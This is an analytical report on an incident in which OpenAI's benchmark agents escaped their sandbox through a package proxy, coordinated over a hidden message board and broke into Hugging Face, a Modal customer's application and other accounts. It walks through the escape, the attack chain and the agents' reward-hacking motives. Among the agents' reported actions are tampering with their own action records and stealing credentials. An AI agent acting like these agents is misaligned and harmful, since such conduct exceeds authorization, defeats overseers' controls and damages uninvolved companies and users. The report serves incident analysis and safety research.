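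The METR and Redwood investigators thought OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions in the break-in, although the question was outside their scope. OpenAI reported that its filters would have flagged the high-risk responses in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is plausible, but a filter that blocks all exploit work would also have blocked the test. The result does not show that the filters can distinguish a permitted attack on a test program from a forbidden attack on another company.

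### Testing the production setup afterward

After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the simple, generic instructions it uses for testing research models with the setup it uses in its products, which includes a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request) and a harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). OpenAI wrote that the tendency to attack infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the production system prompt and harness.

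OpenAI also tried its auto-review system on records of the July attack. In normal use, a second model checks actions that need special permission before they go ahead, and can block them or ask the user to confirm them. OpenAI found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

Both results are encouraging, and the first is large enough to suggest that instructions matter a great deal. But OpenAI called the experiments preliminary and left out much of what a reader would need to judge them:

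- **The size of the effect.** "Can drop" may describe the best result rather than a typical one. OpenAI did not give the rate before or after the change, or the number of attempts.
- **The setup.** OpenAI's shorter post and one part of the technical report refer to the ChatGPT harness and system prompt. Another part of the technical report refers to those of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Since OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, it is also unclear which of them made the difference.
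- **The model.** OpenAI did not name the model it tested. It had locked away the internal research model by late July, so the results may come from a different one.
- **Other agents.** In July, agents influenced each other through the message board. OpenAI did not say whether the new evaluation included anything similar.

Another weakness of the auto-review result is that it comes from replaying old records. In a live run, the agents would have noticed that an action had failed and might have tried something else, as they did in July when they met other barriers. OpenAI also did not report how often the system flags harmless actions, and staff may start to ignore it if false alarms are frequent.

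Even a hundredfold drop might not be enough with this many agents. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's evaluation does not establish that the same reduction would apply to them, but if it did, about seven would remain. In July, one agent found the first working way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others then joined in.

The hundredfold result also raises the question of why OpenAI left these protections off. OpenAI had to remove the filters because they would have stopped the test. Instructions to stay within bounds would not necessarily have stopped it, since an agent can follow them and still attack the program it was assigned. OpenAI did not report whether the production setup lowered the models' ExploitGym scores. If it made little difference, OpenAI could have used that setup in July and still learned what it wanted to know.

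### The unpublished prompt

OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the technical report omits it and that OpenAI had not responded to a question about it. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, but a company can change them for its own tests.

According to an extract in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the researchers' prompt tells the agent that the final exploit "must rely on the given vulnerability". Triggering the assigned flaw and then getting in by an unrelated method does not count.

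The METR and Redwood investigators, who had access to the agents' transcripts, reported that OpenAI's instructions were similar. OpenAI told the agents to use only the assigned flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. This account makes it unlikely that the agents simply took broad instructions too far, although the mention of "complex attack paths" in OpenAI's announcement could suggest that they did. Many agents discussed the restriction at length while looking for ways around it.

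The investigators described a rule about which flaw to use, but they didn't describe any rule about which computers were off limits. Without the full prompt, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay inside the test environment, or whether anything in the instructions encouraged them to keep trying no matter what.

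## How the agents got out and got in

The agents left OpenAI's sandbox through the package proxy. OpenAI had blocked direct connections to the internet, but the proxy needed its own connection to fetch packages. An agent that could make the proxy fetch something else could reach the internet through it. Security specialists call this kind of weakness server-side request forgery.

OpenAI's announcement described a longer route in which the models exploited the proxy, then gained more rights and moved through the research network until they "reached a node with Internet access". OpenAI's later documents give a different sequence.

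### How the agents reached the internet

Agents had broken into OpenAI's proxy, so OpenAI rebuilt it just before restarting its cyber evaluations on July 7. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached a public website, the Chromium bug tracker, at 00:06 UTC on July 8. That was about three hours after the earliest run in the transcripts that Redwood Research and METR reviewed. Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome, and its JavaScript engine is one of ExploitGym's targets.

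On July 9, an agent running on the internal research model gained root access (full administrative control) to the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. Later that night, a second agent independently did the same. It then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it even though it controlled the machine around its sandbox. The agent got around the controls by exploiting weaknesses in the proxy, for which OpenAI had made an exception.

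This version reverses the order in the announcement. In this version, the agent first took control of its machine and then reached the internet through the proxy, without moving through OpenAI's network. OpenAI had already dropped the extra steps in its July 28 update, writing only that the models had gained internet access by exploiting a flaw in the proxy.

The movement between machines may belong to a different event. In the technical report, OpenAI described agents moving through its research infrastructure on July 19, after the break-in was over, and wrote that this activity had not contributed to the break-in. OpenAI's staff were still dealing with the July 19 activity when they discovered the connection to Hugging Face on July 20, so they could easily have merged the two events in the July 21 post. OpenAI did not explain why its account changed.

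Agents had been reaching the internet for more than a day before the refused attempt on the night of July 9, and OpenAI's technical report refers to "zero-day exploits", in the plural. The announcement, however, gives the impression of a single escape through a single flaw.

OpenAI gave no figure for the "substantial amount of inference compute" that the models used looking for a way out. After OpenAI's Black Hat talk, JFrog, which makes the proxy software, put the full chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, or roughly 20,000 AI chips running nonstop for six days. JFrog did not break the number down, so it isn't clear how much went into the escape.

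### Artifactory and JFrog's fixes

In the July 28 update, OpenAI identified the proxy as Artifactory, a product companies use to store and distribute software packages. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), a post dated July 27, confirmed that OpenAI's models had found several previously unknown flaws in self-hosted Artifactory, the version customers run on their own machines. JFrog released fixes for all customers. It had already protected its cloud customers, but self-hosted customers had to install the new version themselves.

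noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026*, an article on an Italian technology site, counts nine flaws fixed in that release, eight of them credited to OpenAI researchers. In its list of security advisories, JFrog rated five of the nine "high" and four "medium". Three let a user make Artifactory send requests to places it shouldn't, which is the kind of weakness an agent would need to reach the internet. Others let a user gain administrator rights or write files in forbidden places.

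None of the nine flaws was rated "critical" by itself. But ToolsLib (2026), a software site, reported that JFrog's release notes warn of a critical attack if the flaws are chained together while anonymous access is on. This setting lets people use Artifactory without logging in. It is off by default, and JFrog advises against it for production systems.

OpenAI did not say whether it had turned anonymous access on, but the evidence suggests that it had. After the earlier break-in, OpenAI removed the shared login from new research workloads, but agents could still use the proxy. One agent's reasoning on July 8 mentions browsing Artifactory "without auth". OpenAI also recorded that on July 9 the proxy issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year. These tokens may not mean the setting was on, because JFrog later disclosed a flaw that could cause some Artifactory versions to issue an anonymous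 token even with it off.

JFrog also praised the speed of the repair, writing in an August 5 addition to its post that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". It didn't say which event it meant. If it meant the outage that led OpenAI to investigate on July 5, agents got out through the repaired system almost immediately. If it meant the alert on July 19, the claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in its July 21 announcement that it was still working with the vendor on a patch. By then, OpenAI had blocked its research workloads from using Artifactory.

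JFrog disclosed 25 more flaws in Artifactory on August 12, including one that OpenAI's agents had used in July to tamper with the proxy's stored files. On August 28 it disclosed a critical flaw that could give an outsider administrator rights under the default settings. Not all of these flaws played a part in July, but they show that a determined attacker could still find many flaws in Artifactory after the first round of fixes.

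### Was the environment "highly isolated"?

OpenAI had some grounds for the phrase. Each run had its own container (a closed-off software environment) that could not connect directly to the internet. The ExploitGym paper had used a similar arrangement. OpenAI also disclosed in the same sentence that the containers had network access, limited to installing packages through a proxy.

OpenAI did not disclose how many other workloads used that proxy. Its research environment ran training as well as evaluations, and many workloads depended on the same Artifactory service. Some also had permitted access to internet content through a separate system. Redwood Research and METR noted that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity apart, so agents in supposedly separate sandboxes could see which packages other agents were fetching and leave each other messages. The agents were therefore not isolated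 from one another even before any of them reached the internet.

The proxy also stored software images for the test machines that agents were supposed to attack. Beginning on July 9, agents exploited another zero-day to replace one of these trusted images with their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement, but agents should not have been able to change the material used to test them.

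By July 13, agents had taken over the proxy that was supposed to limit their access. They used a flaw in how it handled packages to run their own code on it, stole the key it used to sign access tokens, and made themselves administrators.

The environment was designed to be isolated, but "highly isolated" overstates how isolated it was in practice. It relied on one complex piece of third-party software to keep agents off the internet, and OpenAI had known since early July that agents could break into that software. OpenAI's response shows that it could have isolated the agents more strictly. On July 20 it initially denied all outbound network access to research workloads in this environment, and later removed Artifactory from the environment completely. Strict isolation prevents agents from fetching new packages as they work, but for a test of hacking ability OpenAI could have supplied the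 necessary packages in advance.

### Two first accounts of the break-in

The companies' first descriptions of the intrusion into Hugging Face seemed to conflict. Hugging Face wrote that it began with a malicious dataset, and did not mention stolen credentials as the way in. Five days later, OpenAI wrote that a model had combined stolen credentials with zero-days to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, with no mention of a dataset.

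The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, a report from a cybersecurity news site, pointed this out on the day of the announcement. It described Hugging Face's version as "a materially different attack path". That was a reasonable reading of the two texts. The later documents show that both companies were describing parts of the same path:

1. **An outside base (July 9).** Agents took over a code-testing application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without a login. They could run any command there, while the proxy allowed only limited kinds of requests. The base also proved useful from July 10, when Hugging Face rejected some requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server.
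2. **Exposed credentials (July 10).** An agent found access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. The tokens allowed it to upload files to the site.
3. **A dataset that revealed secrets (early July 11).** An agent uploaded a dataset that it had crafted to exploit the way Hugging Face processes new data. When one of Hugging Face's machines opened the dataset, it returned the contents of its own private files, including production credentials. The agent could not yet run commands.
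4. **A dataset that ran code (afternoon of July 11).** Another dataset carried hidden instructions in its settings, and Hugging Face's machine executed them. Specialists call this template injection. It gave agents their first working foothold on a production machine.
5. **Wider access (from the night of July 11).** Agents gained root access to the underlying server and used credentials they found there to enter clusters, groups of machines that run software together. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters.

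Hugging Face's first notice described a vulnerability in its own system that it had already fixed. The notice began at the third step and did not explain how the attacker had been able to upload anything. OpenAI's "one example" was a summary of what its agents had used, which began with the credentials and left out the datasets.

### How accurate were the details?

OpenAI's phrase "stolen credentials" covers two kinds of credentials. The agents uploaded their first datasets using tokens that someone had exposed publicly by mistake. The agents had no right to use these tokens, but they didn't have to break in to get them. The production credentials they later took from Hugging Face's machines were stolen in the ordinary sense. The difference matters to other companies because better protection of Hugging Face's own secrets would not have removed the exposed tokens from the internet.

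The weaknesses were "zero-days" in that Hugging Face did not know about them until agents exploited them, but the term makes them sound exotic. Hugging Face wrote in its technical timeline that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". It thought agents differed from human attackers mainly in their speed and the number of paths they can try. OpenAI emphasized the difficulty of the target more, writing in its technical report that agents could successfully attack "hardened production environments". Hugging Face's description is more convincing for the first steps, which depended on exposed tokens and a system that trusted uploaded files too much. The later movement through its clusters required more skill.

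Hugging Face's first notice also needed a correction, because it said that the malicious dataset had used two ways of running code. The summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), described one way of reading private files and one way of running code. This agrees with OpenAI's report that the first successful dataset did not run any commands. OpenAI also listed a third dataset method, a side route that made a machine return a small part of its working memory but did not give the agents control.

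The technical timeline also complicates OpenAI's claim that the incident shows models finding new ways into real systems "without source-code access". The private files that agents read on the morning of July 11 included the source code of the program that was processing their datasets. About eleven hours later, an agent got that program to run its commands. This attack was more powerful than the first dataset attack, and the source code may have helped agents find it. The first attack still supports OpenAI's claim, as far as the published accounts show.

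### The scale of the campaign

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. It got many of them from the agents' logs on the outside base at Modal, which it retrieved while stopping the intrusion, and compared them with records from its own platform. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

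| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Exploring possible targets |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Moving into Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and code repositories |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and removing traces |

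About 44% of the actions took place on July 11, a Saturday. This fits Hugging Face's first notice, which described the attacker moving through its systems over a weekend.

The total includes actions whether or not they succeeded, so it measures effort rather than damage. When one approach failed, the agents could quickly try another, so individual failures did little to protect Hugging Face.

The number is also a minimum, because it includes only actions that Hugging Face could recover. In its first notice, Hugging Face mentioned both "more than 17,000 recorded events" and "tens of thousands" of automated actions. The METR and Redwood investigators counted about 700 agents in the attack, which would mean only about 25 recovered actions per agent. Many of those agents ran for a long time, so they probably did much more that left no trace in Hugging Face's records, including work inside OpenAI's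 own environment. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent" in the singular, perhaps because it saw hundreds of agents sharing the same outside base and tools.

The campaign lasted about four and a half days, including preparation. Agents spent roughly two and a half of those days in Hugging Face's systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. OpenAI's records support this, with the first disclosure of private files at 04:38 UTC on July 11, a little under two and a half days before the last action Hugging Face recovered.

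Activity began to fall before Hugging Face cut off access on July 13. At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Redwood Research and METR think an outside process probably ended their runs, but could not establish why. Later on July 12, the remaining agents used a stolen credential to join Hugging Face's private network, and early the next day they copied source code from it.

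### Where the companies' records disagree

The two companies' timelines differ most on the outside base. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face recorded the first command with root access there at 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI recorded the first code running on that machine at 08:30 and the first root access at 11:34, more than seven hours after Hugging Face's time. Hugging Face's time is probably more accurate, because the company had logs from the machine itself. OpenAI's entry for root access is labeled "first confirmed", so agents may have had root access earlier.

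The accounts also differ on how many working Hugging Face tokens were exposed. OpenAI counted 14, all with permission to upload, while the METR and Redwood investigators wrote that the agent had found two working credentials. The accounts agree on the time, about 09:40 UTC on July 10, and on what happened next. The agent may have tested or shared only some of the tokens at first, but neither document explains the difference. The discrepancy has little effect on the overall account, since one working token would have been enough to upload a malicious dataset.

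OpenAI's and the investigators' timelines for July 11 match closely. OpenAI put the first theft of private files at 04:38 UTC and the first command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07. The investigators, who reconstructed approximate times from the agents' transcripts, put them at about 04:40 and 16:00. The investigators relied on the two companies for some technical details of how the agents moved through Hugging Face's infrastructure, so their report is stronger independent evidence of when the agents got in than of how far they went afterward.

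## What was accessed, and who else was affected

In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI wrote that its models had obtained test solutions "directly from Hugging Face's production database". It listed nothing else they had taken and mentioned no other affected organization. Hugging Face had reported unauthorized access to internal datasets, credentials and several clusters in its first notice, but was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer data. Later documents provide most of the missing information.

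### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The table combines the inventory in OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's findings, as summarized in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and by Schneier.

| Part of Hugging Face | Access the agents gained |
|---|---|
| Dataset-processing machines | Ran their own code on 41 |
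| Underlying servers | Full control of at least one |
| Clusters | Administrator-level access to one, and a container with control of its host machine in another |
| Credentials | Access to the private network, several cloud environments, code repositories and the internal messaging platform |
| Source code | Copies of four private repositories, and a change to one private repository |
| Internal database | Limited results |
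| Customer data | Five datasets, plus technical records of searches |

Around midnight on July 11, an agent gained what OpenAI calls "administrator-equivalent, read-only" access to a cluster, so it could list the contents but not change them. Within hours, other agents were creating containers, which shows that they could also change Hugging Face's infrastructure. The internal tool for reaching clusters listed about 54 destinations, but OpenAI described deep access to only a few.

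The stolen credentials gave agents access to much more than the 41 machines. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but agents still got into one secret object containing 136 keys. They also obtained signing material, which Hugging Face uses to mark access tokens as genuine. An agent used it to forge a token and download a private file from a user's account. Anyone able to forge tokens might also be able to open private accounts unrelated to a benchmark. The agents therefore took little customer data partly because of what they were looking for, and the amount they took is a poor measure of what they could have reached.

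### The private benchmark files

According to the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline that Schneier reproduced, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. The only customer records the agents read were operational metadata about searches on the server that handles datasets.

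Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted Hugging Face's earlier, more definite description of the data as "the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions stored in five datasets". On July 30, Hugging Face replaced this with the more cautious wording about an apparent connection. OpenAI left "test solutions" in its announcement.

OpenAI's technical report describes two of the files. One was a private 16 MB CyberGym archive, which agents encrypted, split into five parts and uploaded to a public Hugging Face dataset. The other was the 731 MB CyberGym file that an agent downloaded with the forged token. Both probably came from the five datasets, although neither company has explicitly said so.

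OpenAI later said the benchmark material came from private datasets, archives and a file in a user's account, so "production database" is a loose description of the source. Agents did reach an internal database, but Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from it, and no changes made to it from the machines Hugging Face examined.

### What Hugging Face found untouched

Hugging Face's later investigation confirmed the reassurance its first notice gave about public models, datasets, Spaces and published software. This is the most important finding for the many people who download files from the site.

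Agents did have a way to interfere with Hugging Face's software. On July 13, they used a stolen key to modify a private source code repository and open a draft pull request, a proposal to add a change to the main code. This triggered Hugging Face's automated checks, which ran the agents' code and sent a signal over the network. The change never reached the main code or a release. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly warns that "no unauthorized package shipped" does not mean "no write access existed".

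Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the files people came to download, but the agents did add material to the site. They uploaded malicious datasets using real users' tokens and repurposed a public dataset repository to hold stolen data.

### Stolen material in public view

Agents often moved data out of Hugging Face by posting it in public repositories on the same site, where other agents, or anyone else, could collect it. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, came across two of these repositories during routine monitoring. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes how its researchers retrieved 510 of the 544 objects they had found there, all without logging in.

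The agents had encrypted many of the files, but not all. HiddenLayer found these among the readable ones:

- a temporary credential for Hugging Face's Amazon cloud account, which agents posted two to three hours after it was issued and which then worked for another three or four hours
- a database credential with no expiry date, which would work until someone replaced it
- 55 configuration files from a Hugging Face cluster, including one that showed how the company's internal automation creates access tokens for its source code

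HiddenLayer reported the credentials to the affected party and did not publish them. Its files cannot show whether anyone else had copied the credentials first. Deleting the repositories would not have removed every copy, because Hugging Face automatically sends uploaded files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where subscribers could still download them.

For several hours on July 11, an unrelated attacker could have obtained a working credential without hacking anything. OpenAI's announcement describes models taking data for their own use and does not indicate this exposure.

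### Destructive commands in simulation mode

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical timeline, told Forlini that every destructive command the agent sent to a cloud service had a setting called DryRun switched on. With this setting, the service checks a command without carrying it out. An agent can learn, for example, whether a stolen credential would let it delete a server without actually deleting it. Carreira said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

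This is good evidence that the agents did not set out to damage Hugging Face's cloud systems. Damage would not have helped them with ExploitGym, and some of it could have cut off their own access.

The finding is weaker evidence of caution, because a dry run is also a quick and quiet way to find out what a stolen credential permits. A human intruder planning something worse might use one too. The finding also applies only to the destructive cloud commands that Hugging Face recovered. Elsewhere, the agents actually created containers with control of the host machine, connected an outside computer to Hugging Face's private network, changed source code and posted secrets in public.

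HiddenLayer's files also make the agents look less restrained. Their tools went well beyond a search for benchmark solutions. Agents listed everything in the cloud account, looked through backup copies of disks, tried to get into a database and changed a container image for reasons HiddenLayer could not determine. HiddenLayer concluded that nothing in the files distinguished these tools from those of an attacker with much broader aims. However, its sample covers less than nine hours, and some of the tools may have been part of a very wide search.

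### Modal and its customer

On July 27, Hugging Face disclosed that the agents had launched the attack from a sandbox hosted by another company, which it did not name. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the next day that the sandbox belonged to a Modal customer. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) called this "the second company that OpenAI's rogue agent system hacked", but also quoted Bubna denying that Modal's platform had been compromised "in any way". The weakness was in the customer's application, which had no login. On July 29, Hugging Face clarified in its timeline that Modal itself was not breached.

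eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) noted that OpenAI had still not directly confirmed Modal's involvement on July 30. OpenAI did so in its August technical report, where it agreed that the agents had not compromised the platform. Modal has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible, since nothing the agents are known to have done from the application required them to break out of the customer's container.

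Agents used that container as a relay to query other services with exposed credentials, forward traffic through short-lived connections and publish results for other agents. Between July 11 and July 13, they also used stolen credentials to enroll the container in Hugging Face's private network, which let them bypass the network protections on the company's source code.

It isn't clear who the customer was. A source told Axios that the application was tied to the CyberGym benchmark, but Hugging Face's July 30 correction suggests that the benchmark's researchers weren't the ones who left it open. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an unknown third party had set up the application and labeled it CyberGym, and it had an open access point that the original CyberGym software does not include.

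### Four accounts on four services

OpenAI first disclosed other affected services in its July 28 update. It wrote that its models had found publicly exposed credentials and used them to access four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident. It did not name the services, but it described what the models did with each account:

- They used one to relay traffic and stage material for the attack.
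- They used another to store data.
- They only read from the remaining two, which played no part in compromising Hugging Face.

The relay sounds like the Modal customer's application, although OpenAI did not confirm the match and the application required no credentials. But the technical report discusses the application under a heading about exposed credentials, so OpenAI may have been using that phrase loosely.

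The storage account is probably the one on "Organization 1", OpenAI's name for a service that stores software files. By July 9, agents had an exposed credential for a public repository belonging to one of its users. They used the account until July 13 to store responses from other services, stolen credentials, and attack code aimed at Hugging Face, its cloud accounts and OpenAI's own package proxy. The term "data storage" understates this use. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of this account, but the account's owner had unknowingly hosted part of an attack on two companies.

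Agents also misused services without breaking into any account. In one case, an agent put a small program inside a very long web address and gave it to a public screenshot service. The service's browser opened the page and ran the program, which used a stolen token to fetch data from Hugging Face. The service then returned a picture of the page, which the agent decoded to recover cloud storage credentials. OpenAI mentions screenshot services, text-sharing sites and other web tools in its update, and says the models did not compromise any of them.

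### Did anything else match the Hugging Face intrusion?

OpenAI also wrote on July 28 that, "based on our review to date", it had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale. It considered the Hugging Face incident worse because it was a "platform-level compromise", while the other cases involved single accounts.

The later evidence supports this for outside organizations. The agents controlled one customer's container at Modal and one user's account at Organization 1, far less than they controlled at Hugging Face. But on July 19, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own research environment, a compromise about as deep as the one at Hugging Face. The July 28 statement is therefore accurate only if it refers to harm to organizations other than OpenAI.

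The statement was also provisional, and OpenAI did not yet have a complete account of its agents' activity. OpenAI disclosed in its August report that agents in training had used exposed Hugging Face tokens in May. One used a token to look for a protein database file. On May 26, others found six more tokens, created a repository, and built a small application on Hugging Face to relay web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the May 26 activity to the July break-in.

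*AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reported in September that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, had found signs that OpenAI's agents compromised two Hugging Face user accounts in May and mapped parts of its network. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company had notified Hugging Face after reviewing the findings. Neither OpenAI nor the researcher found direct evidence linking this activity to the July compromise. Compromising two user accounts is much less serious than controlling a cluster, so the findings do not overturn OpenAI's statement. But they suggest that OpenAI missed some activity in its own review or did not recognize what it meant. METR and Redwood Research could not check this because their investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents.

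Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reported on 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations:

- **A company with the same name as a fictional target.** Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognizing that the company was real. Anthropic considered this the most serious of the three.
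- **A security company.** Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to the security company, and Claude used credentials from it to go further into the company's infrastructure.
- **A company with a vulnerable web application.** An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into this one, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

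None of these intrusions appears to have gone as deep as the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so they did not need a zero-day to reach the internet. They then used basic techniques to break into systems there.

OpenAI's statement covered only its own models, so Anthropic's findings don't contradict it. But the earliest of Anthropic's cases dates to April, which counts against Delangue's suggestion that the Hugging Face incident was "possibly the first of its kind", at least if that means any case of an AI model breaking into a real company during a test. The findings also show that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that no intrusion occurred, since the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic discovered the intrusions only by reviewing its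 transcripts.

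## What the agents were trying to get

In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI described the break-in as an attempt by "hyperfocused" models to steal test solutions in pursuit of a narrow goal.

Five weeks later, investigators from METR and Redwood Research concluded instead that by the time the agents attacked Hugging Face, they already knew how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. According to the investigators, the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, so that they could get credit for answers they had obtained by cheating.

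### Reward hacking

Both explanations describe reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Suppose a developer asks a model to write a program that sorts lists of names, and gives it one point if the program's output is right for ten test lists. A model that finds the ten expected outputs can earn the point by writing a program that prints them but can't sort any other list.

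The behavior is much older than language models. In its shorter August post, OpenAI described an agent from about a decade ago that learned to play a boat-racing game. The agent found that it could keep collecting the same targets for points, so it never finished the race.

In ExploitGym, an agent that gets the flag without using the assigned flaw has a reason to keep cheating if it believes someone will check its method. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning about how a test works "metagaming".

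### How the investigators worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. It covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed to the behavior. OpenAI asked to include the last question. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

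They had planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, and later about 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A transcript records everything one agent did, along with its chain of thought.

The investigators were not sure that this selection was representative, so they tested it. They searched their transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and found only three of those agents. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and could trace about a quarter of the messages. The investigators had therefore been studying a minority of the relevant activity.

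OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. On the third visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had come into contact with the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated their test with 100 random messages and found the exact action that had produced 93 of them. They estimate that agents in the final set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. This makes their conclusions much stronger, because the evidence no longer depends on which transcripts OpenAI's staff considered important.

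### The message board

The agents built the message board in the package proxy's storage by writing their messages as folder names. Any agent that could install packages could also create folders there, and other agents could see the names.

OpenAI had erased an earlier board when it rebuilt the proxy on July 6. The main board of the Hugging Face attack began on the evening of July 8. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

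At first, many agents asked questions, but later they mostly shared information, especially ways to cheat. They also developed rules for working together. Agents set up personal mailboxes and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from interfering with shared tools. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

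One agent became an important coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

The group was sometimes disorganized. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. OpenAI quoted another complaining that its peers had ignored its requests to pause. The investigators warned that their AI-assisted analysis may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

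About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started took part, although some may have done so only briefly. By the afternoon of July 11, the attack accounted for about 60% of the messages and files on the board.

The 90% figure applies only to agents that were already using the board, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never appeared there. The figure is good evidence of how readily agents joined once they were in contact with others, but it doesn't show how likely a typical agent was to attack another company.

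### The agents already had the flags

According to Redwood Research, the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They worked out from published material how the benchmark generates its flags. One agent then obtained the real flag for its own task and confirmed that it matched.

OpenAI agrees that most of the agents had the correct flag. If they had been trying to get only the flag, they could have submitted it and stopped about two days before any agent got into Hugging Face's servers.

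The agents kept going because they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that OpenAI used the judge it describes, which would reject their flags. The assumption was reasonable, but OpenAI's version had no judge. OpenAI said the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

The mistaken belief strongly affected what the agents did. Some described themselves as "poisoned" once they had seen a flag they weren't supposed to have, because they expected the judge to notice it in their records. Agents with impossible tasks had the further problem that they could not use the assigned flaw. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to make a cheated result look legitimate, including tampering with the records of their own actions. The investigators found no evidence that the agents had discovered a general way to do this by July 13.

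### Why they went to Hugging Face

On the morning of July 9, the agent that had started the message board found a dataset on Hugging Face. It contained records of another model's attempts at CyberGym, the benchmark related to ExploitGym, but access required approval. The agent asked whether any of the others had Hugging Face credentials. Another agent found some the next day.

Records of earlier attempts might contain a solution or reveal how the scoring worked. Some agents also thought that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the machines they were supposed to attack, though the investigators could not determine why. The main coordinator had other agents look for such a connection and seems to have lost interest in the attack when they found none.

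The investigators compared the agents' motives by having an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 8:00 to 9:00 UTC on July 11. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason the agent gave for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure the group could share | 66 |
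| Exploring to see what it could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also classified the agents by their main motive, labeling about 60% as seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as seeking solutions or records of other attempts.

These results support the investigators' conclusion, but they don't rule out stealing answers as a motive, because nearly nine in ten agents mentioned solutions or records. That category is ambiguous, since an agent might want another model's record to learn about scoring. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

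The sample also consists of agents that joined after another agent had found a way to read Hugging Face's private files, so it is better evidence of why the attack grew than of why it began.

Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers was looking for records of earlier attempts at its task. It reasoned that even failed attempts might contain something new, and that it had a large enough budget to "help broader ecosystem".

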